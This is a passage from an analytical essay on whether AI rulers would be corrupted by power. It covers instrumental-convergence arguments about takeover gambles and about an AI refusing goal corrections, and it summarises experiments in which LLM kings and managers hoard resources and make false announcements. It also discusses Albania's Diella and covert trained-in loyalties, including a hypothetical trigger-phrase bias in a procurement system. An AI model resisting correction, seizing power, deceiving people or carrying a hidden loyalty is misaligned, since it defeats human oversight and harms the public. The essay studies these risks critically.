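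Tarsney's conclusion falls between these two views. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same options and some extra ones. But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first position, because it can avoid the fourth for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it has a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Unless we know something about an agent's goals, we can't say which position it would find more powerful.

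This difficulty mostly disappears for an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Anyone with this power can do at least as well by their own goals as in any other position. Others may still be able to take it away. If you order a pizza with friends who will accept whatever you suggest, you have absolute power over the toppings by this definition, even though they could object.

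An agent without absolute power might take risks to get it. If it scores its best outcome as 1 and a failed takeover as 0, and expects 0.6 without attempting a takeover, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. If it expects 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. An agent that already expects a good outcome therefore has much less reason to gamble.

An artificial ruler that already had absolute power wouldn't need to gamble. Giving power back could never improve its position by its own standards, unless those standards included a reason to do so. They could include one, since Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake. If we knew nothing about the agent, this dislike would be no more likely than a liking for power, but engineers could try to make it more likely through training.

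### Goals that never change

An agent also has a reason to protect its goals, since it will probably achieve less of what it wants now if it later wants something else. This sounds like a virtue in a ruler, because a machine whose goals never changed couldn't start out wanting to help people and end up wanting only to stay in office.

But it would also keep any mistake its makers had made. Suppose they tell it to minimise deaths among registered citizens, forgetting that some residents are unregistered. When they notice, they ask to correct the goal. The correction would move money between hospitals, so that each year 5,000 more unregistered people would survive and 200 more registered citizens would die. By the machine's present goal, the change would add 200 deaths a year and prevent none. This gives it a reason to refuse, even if it understands perfectly well what its makers meant. A human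 ruler could be just as stubborn, but he would eventually die. The mistake would cause a net 96,000 deaths over a human reign of 20 years, and 2.4 million over 500 years.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. A woman who stops wanting to run a marathon isn't irrational when she stops training for it.

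This seems right about agents that change their own goals, but it is less convincing when someone else is about to change them. The machine in the hospital example still has its original goal when its makers ask for permission, and refusing is an effective way to save 200 citizens a year. If *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* is right, though, it also undermines the hope that rationality would keep a good ruler good. In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author accepts that an agent might refuse to change its goals because it believed the new ones would make it do something wrong. That would be a moral reason, which instrumental rationality alone can't provide.

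Barrington suggests a way to keep an AI's goals stable without making its mistakes permanent. The AI could prefer that nobody press its off switch but treat interfering with the switch as absolutely forbidden. It could treat resisting corrections to its goals the same way. The makers would still have to word these duties without loopholes. If the wording failed, courts and police could restrain an ordinary official, but not a ruler nobody can overpower.

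A society could also avoid making any goal permanent. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, an online essay about a society of artificial minds, recommends making everyday rules easy to change and basic ones hard to change, but none impossible to change. It argues that a wise rule can become too restrictive when the world changes and the rule doesn't.

### A ruler that lives off its subjects

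So far the artificial ruler has had at least roughly good goals. Mancur Olson's theory of the stationary bandit suggests that even a completely selfish ruler might treat people tolerably. A bandit passing through a village has reason to take everything. If he settles there and nobody else can rob the villagers, he does better by taking only part of each harvest, because people who expect to lose everything stop planting.

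Suppose a country would produce 100 units of goods a year without taxes, and that output falls in proportion to the tax rate *t*, so that it equals 100(1 − *t*). A ruler who lives only on taxes receives 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is greatest when the rate is 50%. If he also receives a quarter of all income after tax, perhaps because he owns farms and factories, his total is

100[*t*(1 − *t*) + ¼(1 − *t*)²].

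This is greatest when the rate is one third. A ruler who receives half of after-tax income does best with no tax at all.

| Ruler's share of after-tax income | Best tax rate for the ruler | Output | Ruler receives | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A quarter | 33% | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| Half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In this example the ruler always ends up with half of what the country produces, but the country produces more when he has a larger stake in the economy. Olson called such a stake an encompassing interest. It also gives the ruler a reason to build roads, though not every road that is worth its cost. A ruler who lives only on a 50% tax won't spend £1 million on a road that would add £1.5 million to output, because he would get back only £750,000.

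This calculation requires neither greed nor fear, so it should work for a machine. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies it to a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants as many paperclips as possible. Making them requires zinc, which humans own. If people could punish the machine for stealing, or move to territory controlled by a rival machine, it would have to restrain itself. Thompson then considers a machine that nobody can punish or escape.

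Suppose a superintelligence can either seize 100 tons of zinc this year or tax people 40 tons every year. If it seizes the zinc, people will be discouraged and produce only enough for it to take 10 tons in each later year. Taxing therefore gives it 60 tons less this year but 30 tons more every year after that. In Thompson's model, it should tax people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would govern as a "rational autocrat" rather than destroy the people who supply it.

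That would be better than extinction, but it isn't good government. Thompson accepts that the machine might enslave people, and argues only that it would have no reason to damage its workforce with pointless cruelty. Leopold II's rule in the Congo suggests that even this may be too optimistic. He had a long-term interest in the territory's output, but the men who killed and maimed people for his rubber worked for commissions, so they had much less reason than he did to care about future production. A superintelligence might control its subordinates better than Leopold did, but without that control, its self-interest wouldn't be enough to prevent such cruelty.

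### A ruler that needs nobody

The ruler in these models shows restraint because it needs human work. Thompson defends this assumption with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even if a machine could produce zinc better than people, its computing power might be worth more in designing spacecraft, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to humans.

Comparative advantage explains why two parties can gain from dividing up work, but it doesn't guarantee that the stronger one gains from keeping the weaker one alive. If a worker produces 10 tons of zinc a year, but the land and energy that support her could run robots that produce 30, a machine ruler loses 20 tons a year by keeping her. Most farmers stopped keeping horses after they bought tractors, even though the horses could still pull ploughs.

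The same patience that made taxing people better than robbing them could then lead the machine to replace them. Suppose it receives 40 tons of zinc a year from taxing humans and could receive 60 tons a year by replacing them with robots, but the switch would use up 500 tons. If it values each year's zinc at 95% of the previous year's, the extra 20 tons a year is worth 400 tons in total, so it keeps the humans. If it values each year's zinc at 99% of the previous year's, the extra zinc is worth 2,000 tons, so it replaces them.

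The essay about artificial minds explains more generally when a ruler's self-interest protects others. A dominant agent may foresee that its behaviour will ruin the society it depends on, but it has a selfish reason to stop only if it can't escape the damage or make others bear it. Power helps it make others bear the damage. Olson's bandit can't escape the damage because he eats what the villagers grow, but a machine with its own mines, factories and power stations could.

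Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence, which he thinks would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But this works only if they have something the machine wants, and a self-sufficient machine would by definition need nothing they produce. They would have to rely on it caring about them for their own sake, and Thompson's model assumes it doesn't.

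## Experiments with AI models in positions of authority

No machine has yet held absolute power, but researchers have begun to put AI systems in charge of small simulated societies. These systems are language models, programs that learn from a huge amount of human writing how to continue a given text. To make one a king, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the king's powers and the state of the kingdom, then asks what the king does. A computer carries out the answer in the simulation.

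Historians struggle to separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it. Experiments with AI models avoid this problem because a researcher can make the same model a king in one run and a peasant in another. But the model's internal settings don't change during play, so power can't gradually reshape it and can only bring out how it already responds to a situation.

### A king and three peasants

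Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share a pool worth $120. In each of 12 rounds, the players take money from the pool, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a limit of $120. So together they can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone and the game ends. A player's score for a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool.

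Borah ran this game with eleven models, five times each, in four versions. In one, all the players are equal and can take up to $30 each. In the other three, one player moves last, after seeing what the rest have taken.

| Version | Powers of the player who moves last | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | None (all move at once) | 52 of 55 |
| Boss | Takes up to $30, like everyone else | 36 of 55 |
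| King | Takes any amount | 15 of 55 |
| King who makes announcements | Takes any amount, and tells the others how much is in the pool | 7 of 55 |

Most of the kings were foolish as well as greedy, so this is not a neat confirmation of Acton's maxim. Suppose the three peasants take $12 each every round, leaving $84. A king who takes it all scores 28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles to $120, so he can take $24 again. He scores 23 in each of the first eleven rounds and 28 in the last, when he takes everything, for a total of 281. A selfish king with any foresight would protect the pool until the last round, like Olson's stationary bandit.

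GPT-4o did almost exactly this, and its pool survived in all five runs. Its king typically took about $15 a round for the first eleven rounds, which would have seemed kind to anyone watching, but took about $75 in the last. The reason given in its output was, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability." The extra $60 gave the king 5 more points and left each peasant with 15 fewer.

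As king, GPT-4o-mini took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which was usually enough to destroy the pool at once. But when Borah tested the model separately on how much a player could take without shrinking the pool, it answered all 50 questions correctly.

A king's power can also do damage by changing how his subjects behave. GPT-5's pool survived every run under a boss and none under a king. The leader took about 37% of what the others had left in both versions, but workers under a boss took more than their sustainable share in 8% of their decisions, while peasants under a king did so in 64%. In many of their written explanations, the peasants treated restraint as pointless when the king could take whatever they saved. So fear of what the king might do seems to have contributed at least as much to the collapse as the king's own greed.

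In the six models that Borah examined for false announcements, kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt had told them that the announcement didn't need to be true and asked them to explain their strategy, so a model could reasonably treat a false announcement as a legal move, like a bluff in poker. For those six models, the lies didn't significantly shorten the life of the pool, but they did move money from the peasants to the king.

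Borah copied the game from an experiment on people, in which 19 kings took an average of $18.16. GPT-4o's king took $17.40 in its first round, while Llama 3.3 70B's took $60. The human kings had less reason to hold back than the models did, because they played only one round and had no future income to protect.

*PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agents managing a shared resource voted on policies and chose a leader. Groups with an elected leader were better off and lasted longer than groups without one.

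### Managers who have to win elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied leaders whom the group could vote out. Five players each receive 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.32 of each token it puts in. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, but each would do better by keeping its own 20 while the others contribute. In most versions, a manager sees who contributed what and can fine or reward the players. Where the players elect the manager, they vote every five rounds.

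The manager's power was often useful. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of its decisions without a manager and in all of them with one. Qwen Plus rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, though it still promised contributions and then didn't make them.

Seyedin and colleagues then paid the manager 5 extra tokens a round and counted how often players privately offered each other deals. The figures are offers per 100 decisions:

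| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

It is doubtful whether this is corruption. In one of its "deals", Claude asked for a vote and promised to reward players who cooperated, as most honest candidates do. Nobody has checked the computer's sorting of private messages against human judgement. The prompt also told every player to maximise its own earnings, and each five-round term paid 25 tokens in salary, so a player that ignored the chance to win office would have been neglecting its instructions.

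In another version, punishment was anonymous, so players who lost tokens no longer learned who had punished them or why. Broken promises rose from 0% to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok, but stayed at 0% for DeepSeek and about 21% for Qwen. The increases are tiny, and Seyedin and colleagues give no margins of error. A group of five players can make at most 500 promises in five runs, so GPT-4o's 2.4% is at most 12 broken promises. The promises were also about players' own contributions, so the result is mainly about how subjects behave when punishment is less open and is weak evidence about rulers whom nobody watches.

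The sitting manager won all 27 elections when all five players were copies of one model, and lost only 4 of 48 in mixed groups. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to challengers splitting the opposing votes, and compare it to leaders staying too long in human institutions. But a group of five Claudes has little reason to replace one Claude with another. A better test would install a manager that fined players unfairly and see whether the others voted it out.

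A model's behaviour without power was a poor guide to how well it managed. GPT-4o contributed almost every time when there was no manager, yet the groups it managed ranked fifth of six in earnings. Grok rarely contributed without a manager, but its groups ranked second. Part of this difference is due to the workers, who were copies of their manager. But when Seyedin and colleagues put different managers over four Qwen workers, Grok's group still earned more than GPT-4o's (1,439 tokens against 1,254). They ran each of these pairings only twice, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing an artificial ruler by how it behaves as a subordinate.

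### Simulated governments

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments using language models. Copies of one model play between 21 and 28 institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court, while another program passes on their messages and decides what happens. The "communist" template concentrates authority in a politburo and a central planner. The "socialist" one has an elected government, a parliament, a constitutional court and a labour council. The "federal" one separates the branches of government as the United States does. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru warn that none of these templates represents a real country.

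A separate model checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuse of entrusted power for private benefit. A run counted as a governance failure if even one segment passed a threshold of seriousness. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed. Each figure is based on 10 runs, except that gpt-5-mini had 8 communist and 12 federal runs.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
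| gpt-5-mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| claude-4-5-sonnet | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| qwen3.5-0.8b | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| qwen3.5-2b | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| qwen3.5-4b | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| qwen3.5-9b | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model, at least for models that don't always fail. This is true of gpt-5-mini and Claude, whose average failure rates differ by 21 percentage points, while the best and worst government templates differ by 58. But they also intend the claim to cover the two smallest Qwen models, and including those reverses the result, with the models' averages ranging over 53 points and the templates' over only 31. The conclusion therefore depends on two models and about 60 runs. With so few runs, Claude's true failure rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97% under the federal template and from 12% to 74%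 under the communist one.

They also suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any structure, because the larger Qwen models failed every time. This is hard to believe. All four Qwen models are small (the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable, failed much less often.

More surprisingly, Claude did worst under the federal template, which has the most formal checks. This seems to count against Montesquieu and Madison, but the scoring method may explain it. The 180 runs contained 28,112 segments, or about 156 each. If the judge flagged 1 segment in 100 at random, 79% of runs would have at least one flagged segment and so count as failures. The federal government also had 28 institutions, compared with 21 and 23 in the others, so it may have produced more opportunities for something to go wrong.

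It also isn't always clear who was corrupt. One of the paper's examples of bribery describes fuel smugglers who "bribe transport officers and divert shipments". A model playing an honest ministry might write this while reporting a crime it had invented. Human readers checked 200 segments and, by majority vote, found corruption in 82% of those the judge had flagged. But they judged whether corruption was present, not whether the model in office had committed it, so some of the flagged segments may be stories about corrupt officials in which the model itself did nothing wrong.

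### Obedience, and help for people who want power

A ruler also needs people to carry out orders. *PAVE* mentions a 2023 experiment that put GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the role of the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. Like many of the volunteers, the models gave a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks when an authority told them to.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied milder kinds of deference in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They had six models talk to each other in roles such as school principal and teacher, or bishop and priest. People of high rank tend to say "we" more and "I" less, and four of the six models showed the same pattern. Words like "I" and "my" made up 1.7% of GPT-4.1's words in senior roles and 2.3% in junior ones. People of low rank also tend to adapt their style to their superiors, but the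 models showed no significant difference between ranks in how much they adapted.

All six models were 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more persuasive in senior roles. They were also more likely to obey an improper request from a superior. GPT-4.1 complied with 9.8% of unsafe requests from a senior character and 6.1% from a junior one. These gaps are small, and instructions could nearly remove them in some models. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 not to show the effect, it complied with less than 1% of unsafe requests, whoever made them.

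Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested in *PowerBench* whether models would help someone else gain power. They sent 24 models 576 requests, none of which proposed illegal or harmful means. In one, a recent graduate wants help becoming the sole official who decides the terms of a national research archive, replacing a vote by all its contributors. The models refused 3% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power and the user would gain nothing, and 24% of those in which the user would take power from someone else. Refusal rates followed this order in all 24 models.

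The models also refused more often when more people stood to lose power. They refused 14% of attempts to take power from one person and 41% of attempts to take it from a whole society, so they still usually helped with the larger attempts. Martorell and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning it on made them refuse less often.

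The models refused more often when the requester identified itself as an AI agent. Among the responses to requests to shift power that changed as a result, between 71% and 76% moved towards refusal. This is mildly reassuring, because other AI systems might be reluctant to extend the power of an artificial ruler that depended on them, although the ruler could pretend to be human. Advising somebody else is also very different from holding power, and a model that refuses to help with a coup might still refuse to give up power itself.

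### Have the models inherited our response to power?

The most obvious explanation for this behaviour is that models imitate the human writing they learn from, which is full of corrupt rulers and officials. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a 2024 simulation of guards and prisoners in which giving models these roles was enough to produce antisocial behaviour. The models' training data probably included accounts of Zimbardo's prison experiment, and the models could have been reproducing the behaviour described there. If so, the result may reflect the popular account of that experiment as much as a fact about people, since Zimbardo's team had told the guards how to treat the prisoners.

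Vijjini and colleagues think the effects of rank come mainly from pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. They found little difference between models that had received different kinds of later training. This is some evidence for their view, but they didn't test any model that had received only pretraining.

Borah tested a simple version of the imitation theory by replacing the word "king" with "Agent D" and "peasant" with "Agent A". GPT-4o's leader still took 30% of what remained, and GPT-4o-mini's still took nearly all of it, so the word "king" wasn't the cause for these two models. They might still have been imitating a familiar kind of character, since the leader moves last and can take everything.

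Another possible explanation is that the models are following their prompts. Seyedin and colleagues told each player to maximise its own earnings and did not tell the manager to serve the group. A manager that traded favours for votes was therefore pursuing its assigned goal rather than abandoning the good of the group. Borah's prompts were more neutral, but they gave each player a formula for "your payoff", and many kings took maximising it as their goal. A future experiment could test this explanation by telling some kings to maximise their own score and others to look after the peasants, while keeping the kings' powers and payoffs the same.

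The models may also respond to incentives, as rulers do in selectorate theory. Deals became more common when the manager's job paid a salary, and less common when the manager lost 3 tokens a round. GPT-4o's king took most of the pool only when it had no future income left to protect. In a test described in *PAVE*, AI agents playing 134 text adventures deceived others, caused harm and sought power whenever this raised their reward. But incentives don't explain the behavior of GPT-4o-mini's king, which gave up eleven rounds of income to gain a few points in the first.

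No single explanation fits all the results. The models seem to have inherited some human habits, such as the way senior people talk. But they behaved very differently in the same role, even though they all learned from broadly similar human writing. The pool survived every run when GPT-4o or Gemini 3.1 Flash played the king, and none when any of seven other models did. This variation would be hard to explain if human writing simply taught models that power corrupts, so the rest of a model's training must matter a great deal.

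The 2025 survey reports that more models preserved a shared resource when researchers prompted them to consider the question "What if everybody does that?", which is close to Kant's test for principles. This result suggests that some of the bad behaviour comes from models not considering a question they can answer, and that prompting them to consider it takes little effort. However, the researchers made sure the models considered the question, and nobody could do that for a ruler with absolute power.

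### From twelve rounds to permanent rule

Borah's king comes closest to an absolute ruler, because the other players can't check or remove it. But it rules for at most 12 rounds and knows when the game will end, and GPT-4o's king behaved quite well until the last round. A king with an endless reign might have kept protecting the pool forever, or it might have turned on the peasants once it no longer needed them. The game can't show which, because the king never gets the chance to become self-sufficient.

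The games also offer a model nothing of value outside them. A Swiss student who took money from a follower could spend it, but a model can't keep its tokens, and its next run starts from the beginning. The argument for instrumental convergence applies to agents whose goals last long enough for power to be useful. Such an agent has little to protect in experiments this short, so they can't show whether it would resist giving power back, or whether flattery, secrecy and years of unchallenged decisions would change a machine that kept learning while it ruled.

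All the tested models are also weaker than the best ones of December 2026, and it is hard to predict how stronger models would behave. Some faults seem to be smaller in larger models. High rank made the smaller Llama model 6.1 percentage points more persuasive, but the larger one only 1.6. But GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o, and its pool collapsed in every run under a king. *PAVE* mentions an experiment in which models trained to reason at length chose a system without punishment for free riders and then took advantage of its absence, while GPT-4o chose the system with punishment and cooperated.

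## AI in public office: Albania's AI minister and public opinion

In September 2025, Albania became the first country to call an AI system a minister. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that the system, named Diella, would make public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts, "100% free of corruption". More than a year later, there is no sign that Diella has awarded a contract.

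### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find public services on e-Albania, the state's website for them. The Albanian Government counted 972,000 interactions with it by September. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models.

When Rama presented his new cabinet, Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. Rama's reasoning resembled the argument for an incorruptible ruler. In an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals, whereas Albania is a country of cousins where it is hard to treat everyone fairly.

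Diella's legal position is weaker than its title suggests. According to Okaz, the list that Albania's president issued does not name Diella as a minister, but makes Rama responsible for creating and operating a virtual AI minister. The government's website calls Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and describes its mission as improving access to services, digitising documents and bringing AI into important sectors. The mission described there does not mention procurement.

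The opposition Democratic Party went to court, arguing that under the constitution only real people may hold government office, and that an algorithm can't be accountable to citizens, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. The party also objects that the decree created a ministry without a legal basis and gave the prime minister powers that the constitution doesn't. The case was before the Constitutional Court in September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), and the government had still not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella.

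The actor Anila Bisha is also suing. She had agreed to let the chatbot use her face and voice for a year, but says nobody told her she would become the face of a minister. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to continue.

Rama answered some of the critics by playing parliament a video of the avatar a week after the appointment. Its script included the line "I have no ambitions or personal interests either", as translated in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the government's programme. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI as a distraction, so that the opposition argued about an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or plans. Whether or not Rama intended this, the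 politician who appoints an AI minister can use it to further his own ambitions, even if it has none.

### What people still decide

So far, people seem to make all the important decisions. In December 2025, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault described a plan to introduce AI at four stages of procurement, with a human expert reviewing its recommendations. That would make Diella an adviser, as long as the experts read the recommendations before approving them. An IT specialist interviewed in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) saw no public evidence that the chatbot had become an autonomous decision-maker. In September 2026, ABC Color reported that officials were still working out what the procurement system should do.

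By November 2026 Rama had announced a second system, Gjoni, to focus on procurement. He also changed the original plan. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand. This is sensible, since losing bidders wouldn't have to trust the system blindly.

No one has measured an effect on corruption or contract prices. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video that gave figures for how much people use Diella, but no procurement results. If Gjoni starts work, the government could test it by randomly assigning it 200 of 400 similar tenders, then comparing how many firms bid, how much the state pays and how well the winners do the work. Without such a comparison, a fall in prices might only mean that materials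 had become cheaper.

### The agency behind the minister

In December 2025, three months after the appointment, a special anti-corruption court put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors have investigated 19 of the agency's tenders, worth up to about €59 million. They allege that a criminal group and senior officials chose winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence against competitors, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case in August 2026, and prosecutors had not yet proved the allegations in court.

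ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself, but the case raises doubts about the people who would have run Diella if it had received the powers Rama promised.

Those people also answer to a politician, because AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority. When Rama introduced Karçanaj's successor, he warmly thanked Karçanaj, with whom he had worked for more than two decades, according to the Albanian Government's transcript. He said the case was for the justice system to decide, and he may be right to think well of her. But a machine with no relatives offers little protection against favouritism if its operators have friends. Kosmo reports that Rama once described Diella as his daughter and said she was very loyal to her father. He was presumably joking, but an impartial procurement official shouldn't be loyal to the prime minister.

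### A candidate and a detector

Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor in 2024 and promised to let a customised version of ChatGPT make the decisions. He called it VIC, for "Virtual Integrated Citizen". Wyoming's secretary of state objected that an AI couldn't qualify as a candidate, but Miller himself could, so his name went on the ballot. During the campaign, OpenAI acted against the chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to make another version. He won 327 votes, about 3%. If he had won, OpenAI could have disabled the chatbot making the mayor's decisions without consulting voters.

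China uses AI in procurement to detect signs that supposedly competing firms have secretly agreed on their bids, such as documents that come from the same computer or contain the same unusual mistakes. The software can't punish anyone, so its effect depends on what officials do with its warnings.

The officials with the most to fear from an AI system that detects corruption may be the ones who decide whether to keep it, and they may decide against it. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on Zero Trust, a Chinese AI system that searched government databases for suspicious land deals, construction projects and property transfers. It had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, but some local governments had switched it off. They may have had good reasons, because the system made mistakes and couldn't explain very well why it had flagged someone.

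### How human corruption gets back in

Even if Gjoni or a later system did award contracts, and felt no greed, fear or affection, people could corrupt its decisions in several ways. The easiest might be to choose the rules it applies.

In a hypothetical tender, two firms bid to build a road. Firm A asks for €10 million and has 5 years of experience. Firm B, which belongs to a minister's friend, asks for €12 million and has 20 years. The machine gives the lower bid 100 points for price and the higher bid 83, and it gives each firm 5 points per year of experience.

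| Weight on price | Weight on experience | Firm A's score | Firm B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 92.5 | 85 | A |
| 70% | 30% | 77.5 | 88 | B |

The machine applies either formula without favouritism, but an official who knows roughly what each firm will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weights, which costs the public an extra €2 million. That choice of weights is also easy to defend, since experience matters in road building.

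False information would also corrupt the machine's decisions. If officials estimate that a €10 million job should cost €15 million, a bid of €14.5 million looks like a saving. The Albanian prosecutors allege that officials inflated tender values in this way and that businesses withdrew complaints under pressure. A machine can't consider a complaint withdrawn out of fear, or a bid that a firm never dared to submit. A more intelligent machine might notice that suspiciously few firms were competing, but it would still need honest police to find out why.

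The people who maintain the system could change it. Denisa Kele, who teaches computing in Tirana, argues in an interview with von Rechenberg, in *Warum Albaniens virtuelle Ministerin mehr Schein als Sein ist*, that an AI minister could become a well-disguised tool for abuse if the people who programmed it are suspected of corruption. The disguise matters because a losing bidder who would suspect nepotism in a human minister's decision might accept the same decision from a computer.

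The hardest kind of interference to find would be a secret loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how an AI could seem to serve everyone while covertly advancing the interests of one person or small group. The head of an AI company, for example, might have a secret loyalty trained into a system that the army later buys. If AI then does most AI development, the system could pass its loyalty on to its successors. The report focuses on attempts to seize a country, but a dishonest contractor could use the same trick on a smaller scale.

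For example, someone might train a procurement system to add a few points to any bid that contains a certain harmless-looking phrase. If the phrase appears in 5 of 1,000 tenders and inspectors check 50 at random, they have a 77% chance of missing all five. Even if they check one, a slightly generous score may not look strange. Inspectors would be more likely to find the bias if they could examine how the system was trained and test it with thousands of altered bids. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for secret loyalties, and safeguards that stop a few people from controlling the most powerful systems by themselves.

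None of these methods requires the machine to have a private interest. They also become more valuable as the machine gains power, because bribing one programmer could then influence every contract in the country, which might previously have required bribing hundreds of officials. But a single system may be easier to inspect than hundreds of officials, if its owners let outsiders inspect it.

### Whether people want a machine to govern

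Surveys have found surprisingly high support for giving AI political power, but the level depends heavily on the question asked. In 2019, IE University in Spain published a survey of about 2,500 adults in eight European countries. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country. The figure was 43% in the Netherlands and 31% in both Britain and Germany.

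In May 2021 the university published a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. This time 51% of Europeans were in favour, with support at 66% in Spain. In China 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed.

The 2019 and 2021 surveys used different questions and covered different sets of countries, so they don't show that support in Europe doubled in two years. In Britain, 69% opposed the 2021 proposal, so at most 31% supported it, which is no more than in 2019. The samples were also small, averaging about 250 people per country, which gives each national figure a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points.

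The 2021 question also combines two proposals: cutting the number of legislators and giving their seats to an AI. Someone who thinks politicians are lazy and overpaid might support the first and hardly think about the second. Researchers could separate the two by asking half the sample only about cutting seats and the other half about cutting them and giving them to an AI. If 45% supported the cut alone and 51% supported the combined proposal, most of the apparent enthusiasm for AI would be dislike of parliament. The Chinese figure is even harder to interpret, since Chinese voters don't choose their national legislators in competitive elections and so would lose little by replacing them.

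In a German online experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich described different ways for the European Union to make decisions and asked people how legitimate each one seemed. People rated decisions by AI alone as less legitimate than decisions by politicians. When AI and politicians decided together, people considered the process and its results about as legitimate as under the current system, though they saw less room for citizens to take part. This suggests that many people who welcome AI in government want it to help politicians and would object if it replaced them.

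The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys that each reach about a thousand people in dozens of countries. In 2025 it found that people tended to trust their AI chatbot more than their elected representatives, and more than the companies that make chatbots. Trusting a chatbot to answer questions is different from wanting it to make laws. People who do like the idea of an AI government may be imagining a chatbot without a company behind it, although Diella and VIC both depended on OpenAI.

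People can answer surveys like these without having to live with the result, whereas Cheyenne's voters had a real chance to put a chatbot in charge. About 97% of them chose someone else. This is only weak evidence of what people think of AI rule in general, because Miller was little known and VIC was an ordinary chatbot with no record in government.

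## Would people be free under a benevolent machine?

Suppose engineers solve every problem described so far. The machine has good aims, understands what people need and will never turn against them, and its rule makes people healthier, richer and safer than any human government has. Several philosophers have argued that people would still lose something, though they disagree about what.

### Mill's good despot

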